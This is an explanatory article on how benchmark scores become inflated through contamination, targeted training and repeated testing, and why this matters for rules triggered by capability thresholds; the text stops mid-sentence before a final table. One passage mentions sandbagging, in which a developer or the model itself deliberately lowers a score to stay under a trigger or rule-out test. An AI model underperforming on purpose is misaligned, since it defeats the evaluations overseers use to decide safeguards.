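# Overfitting of Published AI Benchmark Results and Its Effect on Threshold-Based Rules

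## What does it mean to overfit a benchmark, and why would a rule care?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A model overfits a benchmark when it does better on that benchmark than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Machine learning researchers have long complained about this problem. It now also concerns governments and AI companies, because they have begun to write rules whose duties depend on what a model can do, and benchmark scores are fairly easy to obtain as evidence of that. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points to several provisions of the EU's AI Act that rely on benchmarks.

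### From one question to a score

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 public questions, most at graduate level or beyond. One concerns a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the body, embedded in the attachment of a tail muscle. The model must answer with the number of paired tendons the bone supports.

The test's makers required every contributor to supply the correct answer and a written rationale along with the question (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). A second AI model marks each reply automatically by comparing it with the stored answer, and it accepts equivalent forms, such as a decimal in place of a fraction. Only the right number earns the mark. "I don't know" earns nothing, and neither does a wrong number, however good the anatomical reasoning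 behind it. Most benchmarks work this way, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right. A model that gets 1,000 out of 2,500 right scores 40%, and each additional correct answer adds 0.04 percentage points. Other benchmarks use different tasks, such as the 2,294 real software problems that a model has to fix in SWE-bench, but scores are usually calculated the same way.

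Hardly anyone who reads a benchmark score cares about the particular questions, such as one about hummingbird tendons. The questions are a sample, and the score is useful only to the extent that it predicts how the model would do on questions the makers could have asked but didn't. Overfitting makes the score an unreliable predictor of performance on those other questions.

### Training data and test data

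A model learns by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit its training data. Testing it on the same data would prove little. The University of Cambridge course page *Dataset splitting* explains that a system given only cases from its training data might as well be a lookup table. So developers train a model on one set of examples and test it on others kept out of training.

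Developers usually keep a third set of data, separate from the training data and the real test, to try out the many settings they have to choose. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the widely used multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, divides its questions this way. The benchmark has five development questions for each of its 57 subjects, 1,540 validation questions for choosing settings, and 14,079 test questions.

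This division depends on people respecting it. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that statistical theory would have had researchers lock the test set in a vault, but they put their test sets on the internet for anyone to use. That mattered less when developers assembled their training data by hand. Today's language models train on enormous crawls of the web, and whoever runs the test generally doesn't know what the training data contained.

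### Who can see the questions

A public test set is one whose questions, and usually answers, anyone can download. A private, or held-out, test set is one whose questions or answers developers cannot see. Humanity's Last Exam has a public set of 2,500 questions and a further private set, kept partly to check whether models were overfitting the public one.

Keeping a test private is harder with AI models than with people. To test a commercial model, an examiner normally has to send the questions to servers that the developer controls. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare this with the SAT, the American college entrance test. A student leaves the exam vaguely remembering a few questions, but a developer's servers may log every question word for word, and the log may end up in later training data.

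Hence a category in the middle. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, uses the term "semi-private" for questions that it has never published but does send to outside companies' models. It requires those companies to agree to retain none of the data, and it accepts that some leakage may happen over time anyway. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2*, the page for the second benchmark in the series, sets out the whole arrangement:

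| Set | Tasks | Who can see the tasks | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Anyone | Training a system |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own testing |
| Semi-private evaluation | 120 | ARC Prize, with possible exposure to the companies whose models it tests | The live contest ranking and the standing leaderboard |
| Private evaluation | 120 | A small number of trusted parties | The final contest ranking |

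The last row is an example of final scoring, in which an evaluation on private data decides the ranking after contestants have seen their public scores. ARC Prize borrowed the format from Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle competitors submit entries over weeks or months and watch a public ranking change. The organisers then decide the winner using a separate test set that they use only once (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

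### What counts as overfitting

Suppose a model scores 78% on a public test but would score 71% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. Its published score is inflated by seven percentage points. Overfitting concerns this gap between the score and the model's ability. Strong and weak models can both have inflated scores, and 71% could still be the best result in the world.

A model can overfit a benchmark in three main ways. In contamination, test questions or answers get into the training data, so the model can recall answers it would otherwise have to work out. In benchmark-targeted training, informally "benchmaxxing", the developer trains the model on a test's style, format or subject without using its actual questions, like Hardt's example of the weaker student who came better prepared for the exam. In test reuse, the developer scores many versions of a model on the same test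 and keeps the highest scorer, which will have come out on top partly because it is better and partly because it happened to suit those questions. None of these requires cheating, and a developer can do the first or the third without noticing.

The definition specifies "same kind and difficulty" because a model can score lower on a private set simply when the private questions are harder. ARC Prize ran into this with its first benchmark, whose public questions seemed to be easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists four possible reasons for such a gap, only two of which are overfitting: small sets of questions, contamination, solutions that overfit the public examples, and differences in difficulty. For the second benchmark, the organisation tried out candidate tasks on more than 400 members of the public and matched the sets, so that a system's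 scores on them should agree to within one percentage point unless it has overfitted. Without such matching, a gap between public and private scores is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure inflation.

### Chance error and saturation

Small sets of questions cause trouble because of chance. Give a model 120 questions from a large pool, then another 120 from the same pool, and the two scores will differ even if everyone has behaved perfectly. For a score *s*, written as a fraction, on a test of *n* questions, the usual estimate of this chance error is the standard error:

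√( *s* (1 − *s*) / *n* )

If a model would answer 60% of the whole question pool correctly, its score has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points on a 120-question test and about 1 point on a 2,500-question test. The score will fall within two standard errors of 60% roughly 95% of the time, so any result from 51% to 69% would be unremarkable on the shorter test.

Chance error is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, while overfitting by definition raises it. Adding questions to a test reduces chance error but doesn't help if the model has memorised the answers. Test reuse is harder to classify because it turns chance error into inflation when a developer tests many versions of a model and picks one that scored well by luck.

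Saturation is a different problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. For example, if two models score 97% and 95.5% on a 500-question test, the gap is 1.5 points. By the formula above, it would have to exceed about 2.4 points to be distinguishable from luck at the conventional 95% confidence level, so the test can't reliably rank the two models. If the top models were bunched together at 30%, Akhtar and colleagues would call the benchmark stagnant, because a better model would still have room to pull away.

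A benchmark can be saturated without being overfitted. Models may score 97% because they have learned to do the task, in which case the score is accurate but no longer useful for telling them apart. They may also score 97% because they trained on the answers, and readers cannot tell from the score alone which happened.

### What a rule does with a score

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule or framework requires some action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that can provide instructions for acquiring biological weapons; a company might decide that such a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Nobody can observe a model's ability directly, so someone has to choose a test, and often a score on that test, to represent it.

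A rule can use a benchmark score in different ways. A law might require any model that scores 60% or more on a certain hacking test to go to a government laboratory for inspection before release. The 60% is a trigger, a score at or above which duties begin. A health regulator might approve an AI system for sorting emergency patients only if it gets at least 90% of a bank of clinical cases right. The 90% is a pass mark, a score the model must reach for approval. A company's safety policy might let it skip an expensive trial with human volunteers if its model answers fewer than 20% of a set of virology laboratory questions correctly. The company is using the questions as a rule-out test, one on which a low score counts as evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

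A developer benefits from a high score on the clinical cases and low scores on the other two tests. An inflated score could put an unsafe product into hospitals or send a fairly harmless model to the government laboratory. The opposite danger, on the trigger and the rule-out test, is sandbagging, in which the developer or the model itself deliberately lowers the score. Even without sandbagging, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that proving the absence of a capability is difficult, partly because small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers.

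Some rules avoid test scores altogether, at least at the first step. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation at which a rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts the leading companies, whose safety frameworks define capability thresholds, with regulators, who have used computation as a proxy. The EU's threshold, for example, is 10²⁵ FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so about 53,000 of those chips would reach the EU's threshold in a week.

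Compute thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, outsiders such as the company that rents out the chips can check it, and training on old test questions won't make a small training run look like a large one. But compute is only loosely related to danger, so some models above the threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter, with evaluations of what the model can do helping to decide which safeguards it needs. Koessler and colleagues reach much the same view, and for now they would have companies rely mainly on capability thresholds. This is sensible, but it makes the decision depend largely on measurements that developers can inflate.

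A threshold rule also depends on the scores themselves, while a ranking depends only on their order. If every developer's result were five percentage points too high, a customer could still pick out the best model, but the imaginary hacking law would apply to a different set of models. Suppose its test has 500 questions, so that the trigger is 300 correct answers. A model with 299 goes on sale, while a model with 300 goes to the laboratory. The standard error at that level is about 11 questions, and five points of inflation would add 25 correct answers to a model's score.

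A published score may reflect how well a model fits the test more than how capable the model is. Under a threshold-based rule, a difference of one question can trigger a legal duty or cancel a release. How much this matters depends on how much overfitting usually inflates scores and whether the people who write and apply the rule can detect it.

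## How can a score rise through repeated testing alone?

Test reuse is when a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score. This can raise the score even if no one sees the answers and the model gets no better at the task. It works on private test sets as well as public ones because the developer needs only the scores. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), developers commonly tune a model's settings on the test itself.

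### The luck in a single score

Each question adds 1 or 0 to the count of correct answers, with a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) if the model's true accuracy is *p*. The score is the average over *n* independent questions, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and its standard error is the square root of that.

The standard error of a model's score is about 2.2 percentage points if its true accuracy is 60% and the test has 500 questions. This assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same passage, a model that misreads it may answer all ten incorrectly, so the actual standard error is larger.

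Errors like these average out to zero only as long as nobody uses the scores to choose between models.

### The best of twenty

Suppose the developer has 20 versions of the model that each have a true accuracy of 60% but make mistakes on different questions. Their scores on the 500-question test will vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring version will score about 64%. If the developer publishes that score, it will overstate the version's true accuracy by about four points. On 500 new questions, the same version would score 60% on average.

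| Versions tested | Average score of the best one | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 2.5 |
| 20 | 64.1% | 4.1 |
| 100 | 65.5% | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 67.1% | 7.1 |

Most of the increase in the score comes from the first few versions. A developer who wanted to stay below a trigger could instead publish the worst of the 20, which would score about 56%.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for models of equal ability, in which the top score is too high by about δ/√*n*. Here *n* is the number of questions, and δ is the average size of the largest of the models' random errors before dividing by √*n*. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves the inflation. The value of δ is smaller when the models fail on many of the same questions, as versions of one model usually do, because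 their scores then differ less by chance. If the correlation between any two versions' results were 0.75, the inflation from picking the best of 20 would fall from four points to two.

The same thing happens when readers look at the top model on a public leaderboard. Xu and colleagues examined 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the SWE-bench software test. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which the researchers estimate is 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, they estimate that the top score was too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. To check the method, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These estimates cover only the entries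 on the leaderboard, and any selection that developers made privately beforehand would add to the overestimate.

A score can rise without any change to the model. Developers now use automated tools that try many sets of instructions on the same model, score each set on benchmark questions and keep the best. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this as another case of the winner's curse. They propose fixing a shortlist of instruction sets, then repeatedly splitting a separate pool of questions, using one part to choose a set and the other to score it. They tested this with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that reporting the score that led to the winner being chosen could change the conclusion about whether tuning had beaten the default instructions.

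### Why the usual guarantee fails

The average inflation leaves open how wrong a score could be in a bad case. There is a standard guarantee for this, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take as their starting point. If a developer fixes *k* models before any contact with the test, the probability that even one of their scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

2*k* · exp(−2ε²*n*)

Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a single model's score on *n* questions is wrong by more than ε to 2 exp(−2ε²*n*). The probability that at least one of *k* models has an error that large is at most *k* times this limit. Solving for ε shows that the largest error is of the order of √(log *k* / *n*). For 20 models and 500 questions, all the scores will be within 8.2 points of the truth with 95% confidence. For a million models, the margin is still only 13.2 points, because *k* is inside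 a logarithm. The bound holds however similar the models are, provided that nobody used the test questions to choose them.

Ordinary development breaks that condition. A developer tests a version, sees the score, changes something and keeps the change if the score goes up. The second version then depends on the test questions through the first version's score.

Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows what this does to the guarantee. A 500-question test can return 501 different scores, from 0 to 500 correct. The developer might respond to each of them differently, so there are up to 501 possible second versions, about 251,000 possible third versions, and so on. The developer will build only 20 of these, but the test questions help to determine which 20. The guarantee therefore has to cover every version the developer might have built, which is up to (*n*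 + 1)^*k* of them. The logarithm of that number is *k* log(*n* + 1), so the limit on the error becomes

√( *k* log(*n* + 1) / *n* )

up to a constant factor. The number of tests is no longer inside the logarithm. For 20 versions and 500 questions, the 95% guarantee loosens from 8 points to about 36, which is useless.

The guarantee is useless, but a better proof could improve it by at most a logarithmic factor. Blum and Hardt showed this by giving a recipe for producing errors of about the size it allows.

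### How to score 60% by guessing

Take a test of 4,000 yes/no questions whose answers are secret. The attacker knows nothing about the subject and doesn't read the questions.

1. Submit 400 sets of random answers, tossing a coin for every question, and write down the 400 scores.
2. Keep each set that scored above 50%. In each set that scored below 50%, reverse every answer, which turns a score of 49.4% into 50.6%.
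3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 400 sets now give, and submit the result.

A random set gets 2,000 answers right on average, but a given set typically gets about 25 more or fewer. After step 2, all the deviations are upward, so an average set has about 2,025 right answers. On any one question, an average of about 202.5 of the 400 sets will be right, compared with 200 by pure chance. The standard deviation of that count is 10, so the majority has an advantage of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is enough to make it right on about 60% of the questions.

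In general the gain over 50% is about

(1/π) · √( *k* / *n* ) ≈ 0.32 √( *k* / *n* )

as long as *k* is much smaller than *n*. Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. They prove that its gain is of the order of √(*k*/*n*) without working out the constant, which comes to about 0.23 by the same reasoning. Their version would reach about 57% here.

If the attacker had published the best of the 400 random sets, it would have scored about 52%. The majority vote does better because it uses a little information from every score. The improvement doesn't carry over to other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 determined the public ranking. The final submission did well on those 4,000 and no better than chance on the other 8,000.

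An honest analyst can also inflate a score by accident. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a simulation in which 10,000 attributes and a yes/no label were all random, so no method could truly beat 50%. The simulated analyst picked attributes that seemed to correlate with the label, checked that each correlation had the same direction in the held-out data, and combined up to 500 of them into one predictor. Many researchers would consider this good practice. The predictor scored over 63% on the held-out data because the analyst had already used those data to choose the attributes.

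Tests with more possible answers are harder to attack. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that if the attacker starts with no knowledge, the number of submissions needed for a given gain rises at least in proportion to the number of options. They then attacked ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 categories, starting from a model that was right about 75% of the time. Random guesses among all the categories would rarely have been right, so their most effective strategy was to choose only between the model's top two guesses for each image. After 5,000 submissions, their best attack had gained about 3%. They note that such an elaborate attack is less likely to happen by accident.

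### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, is to publish fewer scores. The organiser sets a step, say one percentage point, and compares each new submission with the best published score. If the submission beats that score by more than the step, the organiser publishes its score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score. With a published best of 70%, a submission that gets 70.6% and one that gets 40% both receive the reply "70%".

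The majority-vote attack needs to know whether each random set scored above or below 50%. Once one lucky set has put the published best above that, nearly every later set gets the same uninformative reply. The best score can also rise only a limited number of times, at most about 100 with a one-point step. That leaves far fewer possible histories for a guarantee to cover. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score will very probably stay within an error of order

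( log(*kn*) / *n* )^(1/3)

of the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. Developers may choose their models in any way they like, and *k* is back inside the logarithm.

The guarantee is weak for tests of ordinary size. With 400 submissions and 4,000 questions, the full theorem allows for an error of more than 20 points. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulation. Even with an attack adapted to it, the error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random submissions. They used a variant that sets its own step, roughly by requiring an improvement of one standard error over the previous best. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The new ranking was almost the same as the original, with a few places changed in the top ten, so the protection did little harm to honest competitors. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing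 a shaky ladder*, later added randomness to the method, which makes the error shrink faster as the test grows, in proportion to *n*^(−0.4) instead of *n*^(−1/3).

The proof assumes that the test questions are independent draws from the population the organiser cares about. It covers only the best score, so a developer whose submission falls short learns almost nothing about how good it was. If the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, a team can get round it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test must then grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

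Many AI benchmarks pose a more serious problem because they report separate scores for several tasks. A model can then be the best at coding, or on some weighted average, without being the best overall, and each kind of "best" gives the developer more feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that with a fixed number of criteria, the necessary test size grows with log *k*, as it does for a single score. If the number of criteria grows in proportion to log *k*, the necessary size grows with √*k*, which eliminates the Ladder's advantage.

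Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks that had five to ten criteria each. Each submission sent every question to one of two existing models at random, and a majority vote then combined these choices. In one condition, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, it saw the task-by-task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. With task-by-task scores, the attacker came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, compared with 49% with the overall score alone. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

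The Ladder may also help explain why reusing a test often does less harm than it could in theory. Blum and Hardt observe that researchers who use a test only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves.

### The reusable holdout

Unlike the Ladder, Dwork and colleagues' method lets a developer ask about any model, whether or not it is the best so far. The method requires two sets of data: a training set, which the developer can use freely, and a holdout set, which the developer can access only through the method.

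Suppose the threshold is four percentage points and a model scores 78% on the training set. If the model scores 76% on the holdout set, the gap is within the threshold, and the method returns the 78% that the developer already had. If the model scores 71% on the holdout set, it has overfitted the training data. The method then returns 71% plus a small random amount and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the method stops answering. It also adds random noise to the threshold, so a developer can't work out the exact holdout score by probing for the point where the reply changes.

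The noise provides differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal data. It means that replacing any one item in the holdout set would barely change the probability of any sequence of replies. A developer therefore learns very little about any particular item from the replies, so they can't fit a model to the individual items.

Let *m* be the number of questions the developer asks, *B* the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer will be within τ of the truth, with probability at least 1 − β and until the developer has overfitted the training set *B* times, if the holdout set has a size of the order of

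( ln(*m*/β) / τ² ) · √( *B* ln( ln(*m*/β) / τ ) )

The first factor is the amount of holdout data needed to test *m* models chosen in advance. The second accounts for the developer's ability to adapt, and it depends mainly on *B*. A developer can therefore ask a number of questions that is exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as the overfitting budget *B* grows more slowly than the square of that size. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with random data, the method stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout set, even though they used less noise than the proof requires.

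This guarantee, too, assumes that the holdout items are independent draws from the right population and that nobody has any other access to them. A benchmark with public and private questions could use the public questions as the training set. But a model that had memorised the public answers would show a large gap between its public and private scores every time, and its developer would soon use up the budget.

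The added noise is also awkward for a rule under which a single benchmark question can decide whether a duty applies. The noise may be unavoidable, since *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) reports that every known method for the general problem relies on it unless the method makes special assumptions.

### Submission limits and rounded scores

Kaggle has mainly relied on limiting how often a team can submit and, to a lesser extent, on rounding the scores.

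Limiting submissions reduces the inflation, but less than proportionally. The gain from the majority-vote attack grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so cutting submissions from 400 to 100 only halves the gain, from ten points to five. If a developer merely picks the best of several equally good versions, testing five versions instead of 20 reduces the inflation from 4.1 points to 2.5.

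Rounding the reported scores does little to prevent this. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works if scores are accurate only to within 1/√*n*, which is about 1.6 percentage points on a 4,000-question test, so rounding to whole percentages would not stop it on a test that size. Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which by the same calculation could make a difference only on a test with more than ten billion answers. An organiser could round much more coarsely, but the ranking would then hide most of the differences it is meant to show.

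All these defences also depend on someone other than the developer doing the scoring. With a public test set, the developer can run the test on its own computers as often as it likes, and readers of the published score cannot tell whether it came from one attempt or a thousand. Final scoring on unused questions avoids the problem, since no earlier result on those questions can have influenced the model. But a developer who sees the result and keeps improving the model needs a new set of questions next time.

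## Do rankings change when hidden questions decide the final score?

Kaggle contests offer the longest record of what happens to a ranking when hidden questions replace visible ones. The organiser gives competitors a training set with answers and a test set without them. Kaggle randomly divides the test set into a public part and a private part, but competitors receive one shuffled file and shouldn't be able to tell which items are in which part. They submit predictions for the whole file, and Kaggle's server marks both parts straight away. The private scores decide the winner, and Kaggle reveals them only when the contest ends.

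Public scores tend to run slightly high even if nobody tunes anything deliberately. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of Kaggle's first 15 years, explains that the public ranking shows each competitor's highest-scoring public submission. The winner's curse therefore applies to anyone who submits more than once.

A Kaggle contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson in particle physics data shows what serious overfitting looks like. It drew close to 2,000 participants, a record for Kaggle at the time. Lubos Motl's team led the public ranking but finished eighth in the final ranking. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team's results on the public data have a sharp peak that is missing from its results on the private data. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

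*MLE-bench* (2024) compares AI agents with the human competitors in past Kaggle contests. It uses the private rankings because its makers found that submissions sometimes overfitted the public ones.

### 120 contests

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores across 120 contests in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). They started from the 1,461 competitions then on Kaggle and kept the classification contests that had at least 1,000 submissions and used a scoring measure shared by at least ten contests. Of the 120, 34 were scored by accuracy, the percentage of items a submission got right. The others used one of four more complicated measures.

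Because the questions are divided at random, the public and private parts are equally hard on average. If public scores are consistently higher, the likely reason is that competitors have adapted their submissions to the public part.

Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the four accuracy contests with the most submissions. In all four, public and private scores rose together by almost the same amount. If overfitting were widespread, private scores would have levelled off while public scores kept rising. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public test items. With that many submissions, the majority-vote attack could in theory add about 12 points on a yes/no test of that size, but no such inflation occurred.

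Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, who have adapted most to the public part of the test. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores for the top 10% of submissions in four contests. Public scores were about one point higher in a contest to predict insurance purchases, where the best entries got only about 55% right. In a speech recognition contest, private scores were higher by a similar amount. The other two contests showed little difference.

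Across the 34 accuracy contests, the average gap was mostly within two points of zero and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five contests had larger gaps, and each had an obvious fault:

| Contest | Problem |
|---|---|
| Robot surface detection | The organisers confirmed that the public and private parts differed systematically |
| Classifying brain recordings | About 4,000 test items came from only seven people |
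| Contest 12681 | The public part had 90 items |
| Contest 12349 | The private part had 209 items |
| Contest 5903 | The private part had 100 items |

A score of 80% on 90 items has a standard error of about four points, so we should expect large gaps on a test that small. The brain recordings have the same problem, though less obviously, because items from the same person are not independent.

There were some signs of mild overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test items would produce a public-private gap as large as the real one. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top 10%, and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. But when a test has 200,000 items, even a tiny gap is statistically improbable, and many teams used the same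 software, so their errors were related. Roelofs and colleagues estimate that the effect is typically less than one point of accuracy. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set reused in this way.

These results are reassuring about test reuse, but they aren't evidence about contamination, because the competitors didn't have the test answers and the organiser gave them all the same training data.

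### Losing places by luck

Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and deliberately left ranks out of their analysis, because ranks can change a great deal when nobody has overfitted.

Suppose that 50 entries would each get 80% right on an unlimited supply of test items, with independent mistakes, and that the public and private parts of the test have 5,000 items each. Because of the winner's curse, the public leader will score about 81.3% on average. On the private part its expected score is 80%, and it is as likely to finish fiftieth as first. A fall from first to thirtieth, which would look terrible, would reflect a drop of little more than one percentage point.

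An organiser can find out which places are secure by resampling the test, which means drawing many new tests at random from the old items, allowing repeats, and ranking the entries on each one. When researchers did this for the Higgs contest, the winner, Gabor Melis, was secure in first place. The second- and third-placed entries could easily have swapped, but both were well ahead of fourth.

A small private test can make a leading system look overfitted when it isn't. *MS MARCO* (2021) examines a leaderboard for systems that rank search results, with 5,793 public queries. The researchers rescored the entries on 45 hidden queries, resampling 1,000 times. On average, the public leader came third or fourth, depending on the measure. The hidden queries may have exposed some overfitting, but chance errors are about 11 times as large on 45 queries as on 5,793. These errors can lower a leader's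 rank but can't raise it above first, so even an entry that truly was the best would average below first on such a small test.

A change in rank is weak evidence of overfitting unless the score has also fallen by more than chance would explain. The Higgs case is convincing mainly because the team described what it had done.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

Most famous benchmarks never had hidden questions, so anyone who wants fresh ones has to create them the same way the originals were made, which has proved very hard.

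Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images for two image recognition tests that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade: ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten categories. They returned to the original image sources and followed the original instructions. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and paid online workers to check them. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the job of the student labellers. They then ran a decade's worth of models on the 10,000 new ImageNet images and 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images.

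Every model did worse. Scores fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Original score | New score | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
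| ImageNet | NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The change of leader on ImageNet is due to chance. The new leader had been fourth on the original test, less than half a point behind the old leader, and the two have the same rounded score on the new test.

Recht and colleagues argue that the 11-point fall is not a case of overfitting. Researchers had tuned the later models on the old test for longer, so overfitting should have made a one-point gain on the old test correspond to less than a point on the new one. Instead, it corresponded to about 1.1 points on ImageNet and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, and the newest models' scores fell the least.

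Chance could explain about one point of the fall in scores. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the rest to slightly harder images. They had asked workers to pick out the images that matched a label, and recorded the share of workers who selected each one. On average, workers selected the original ImageNet images 71% of the time. The main new test averaged 73%, and scores fell by 11.8 points. A second version, using images that at least 70% of workers had selected, averaged 85%, and scores fell by only 3.2 points. On a third version, made from the images workers selected most often, scores rose by 2.1 points.

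All three versions used correctly labelled images from the same collection, but the average score varied by 14 points depending on the version. That is about the gap between the best and worst neural networks, excluding AlexNet and similar early models.

Scores fell on the main version even though it matched the original on this measure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to a statistical bias in the matching. Because only about ten workers judged each image, some images got more votes than they deserved and were harder than their vote counts suggested. Remeasuring and correcting for this left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point fall unexplained, give or take 1.5. Overfitting is one possible reason for the remainder.

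Recht and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in their argument. If years of tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and later improvements would still have looked real. Ruling this out requires a test set randomly split into public and private parts. Kaggle has such test sets, and Roelofs and colleagues found no general drop from public to private scores there.

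The evidence by 2020 was fairly reassuring. Scores could fall a long way on a rebuilt test, mostly because the new test was harder, but the order of the models largely held. However, the models in these studies had all trained on much the same data. Recht and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the lack of overfitting, since using the same process and training set limits how much models can differ.

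### The index that changed in October 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several benchmarks into one score out of 100. When it released version 5 on 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) said that 60% of the index now came from tests with private questions or answers, the first time such tests had made up the majority.

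Under the new version, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fell further behind closed models, which run only on servers that the developer controls or approves. The best open-weight model was three points behind the best closed one under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 46. Artificial Analysis counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights. The best models whose weights were already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, each scored 32.

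The details of the index don't support very well the conclusion that the open-weight models had been trained for the public tests and that the private tests exposed this. The Chinese technology site IT之家 drew roughly that conclusion, writing that the new version had removed the part of the scores that came from optimising for public questions.

Artificial Analysis had already doubled the share of hidden questions in its index to 40% on 4 September, with the stated aim of preventing gaming, and version 4.3 raised it to 45%. Version 5 therefore added only 15 percentage points. According to the Artificial Analysis methodology, the four tests that were already private still account for 45% of the index. The added 15% is FrontierCode 2.0, a new private test from the company Cognition, in which a model has to change real software well enough for its maintainers to accept the change.

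The published results make it possible to work out where most of the 12-point gap comes from. Each test contributes the difference between the two models' scores multiplied by the test's weight:

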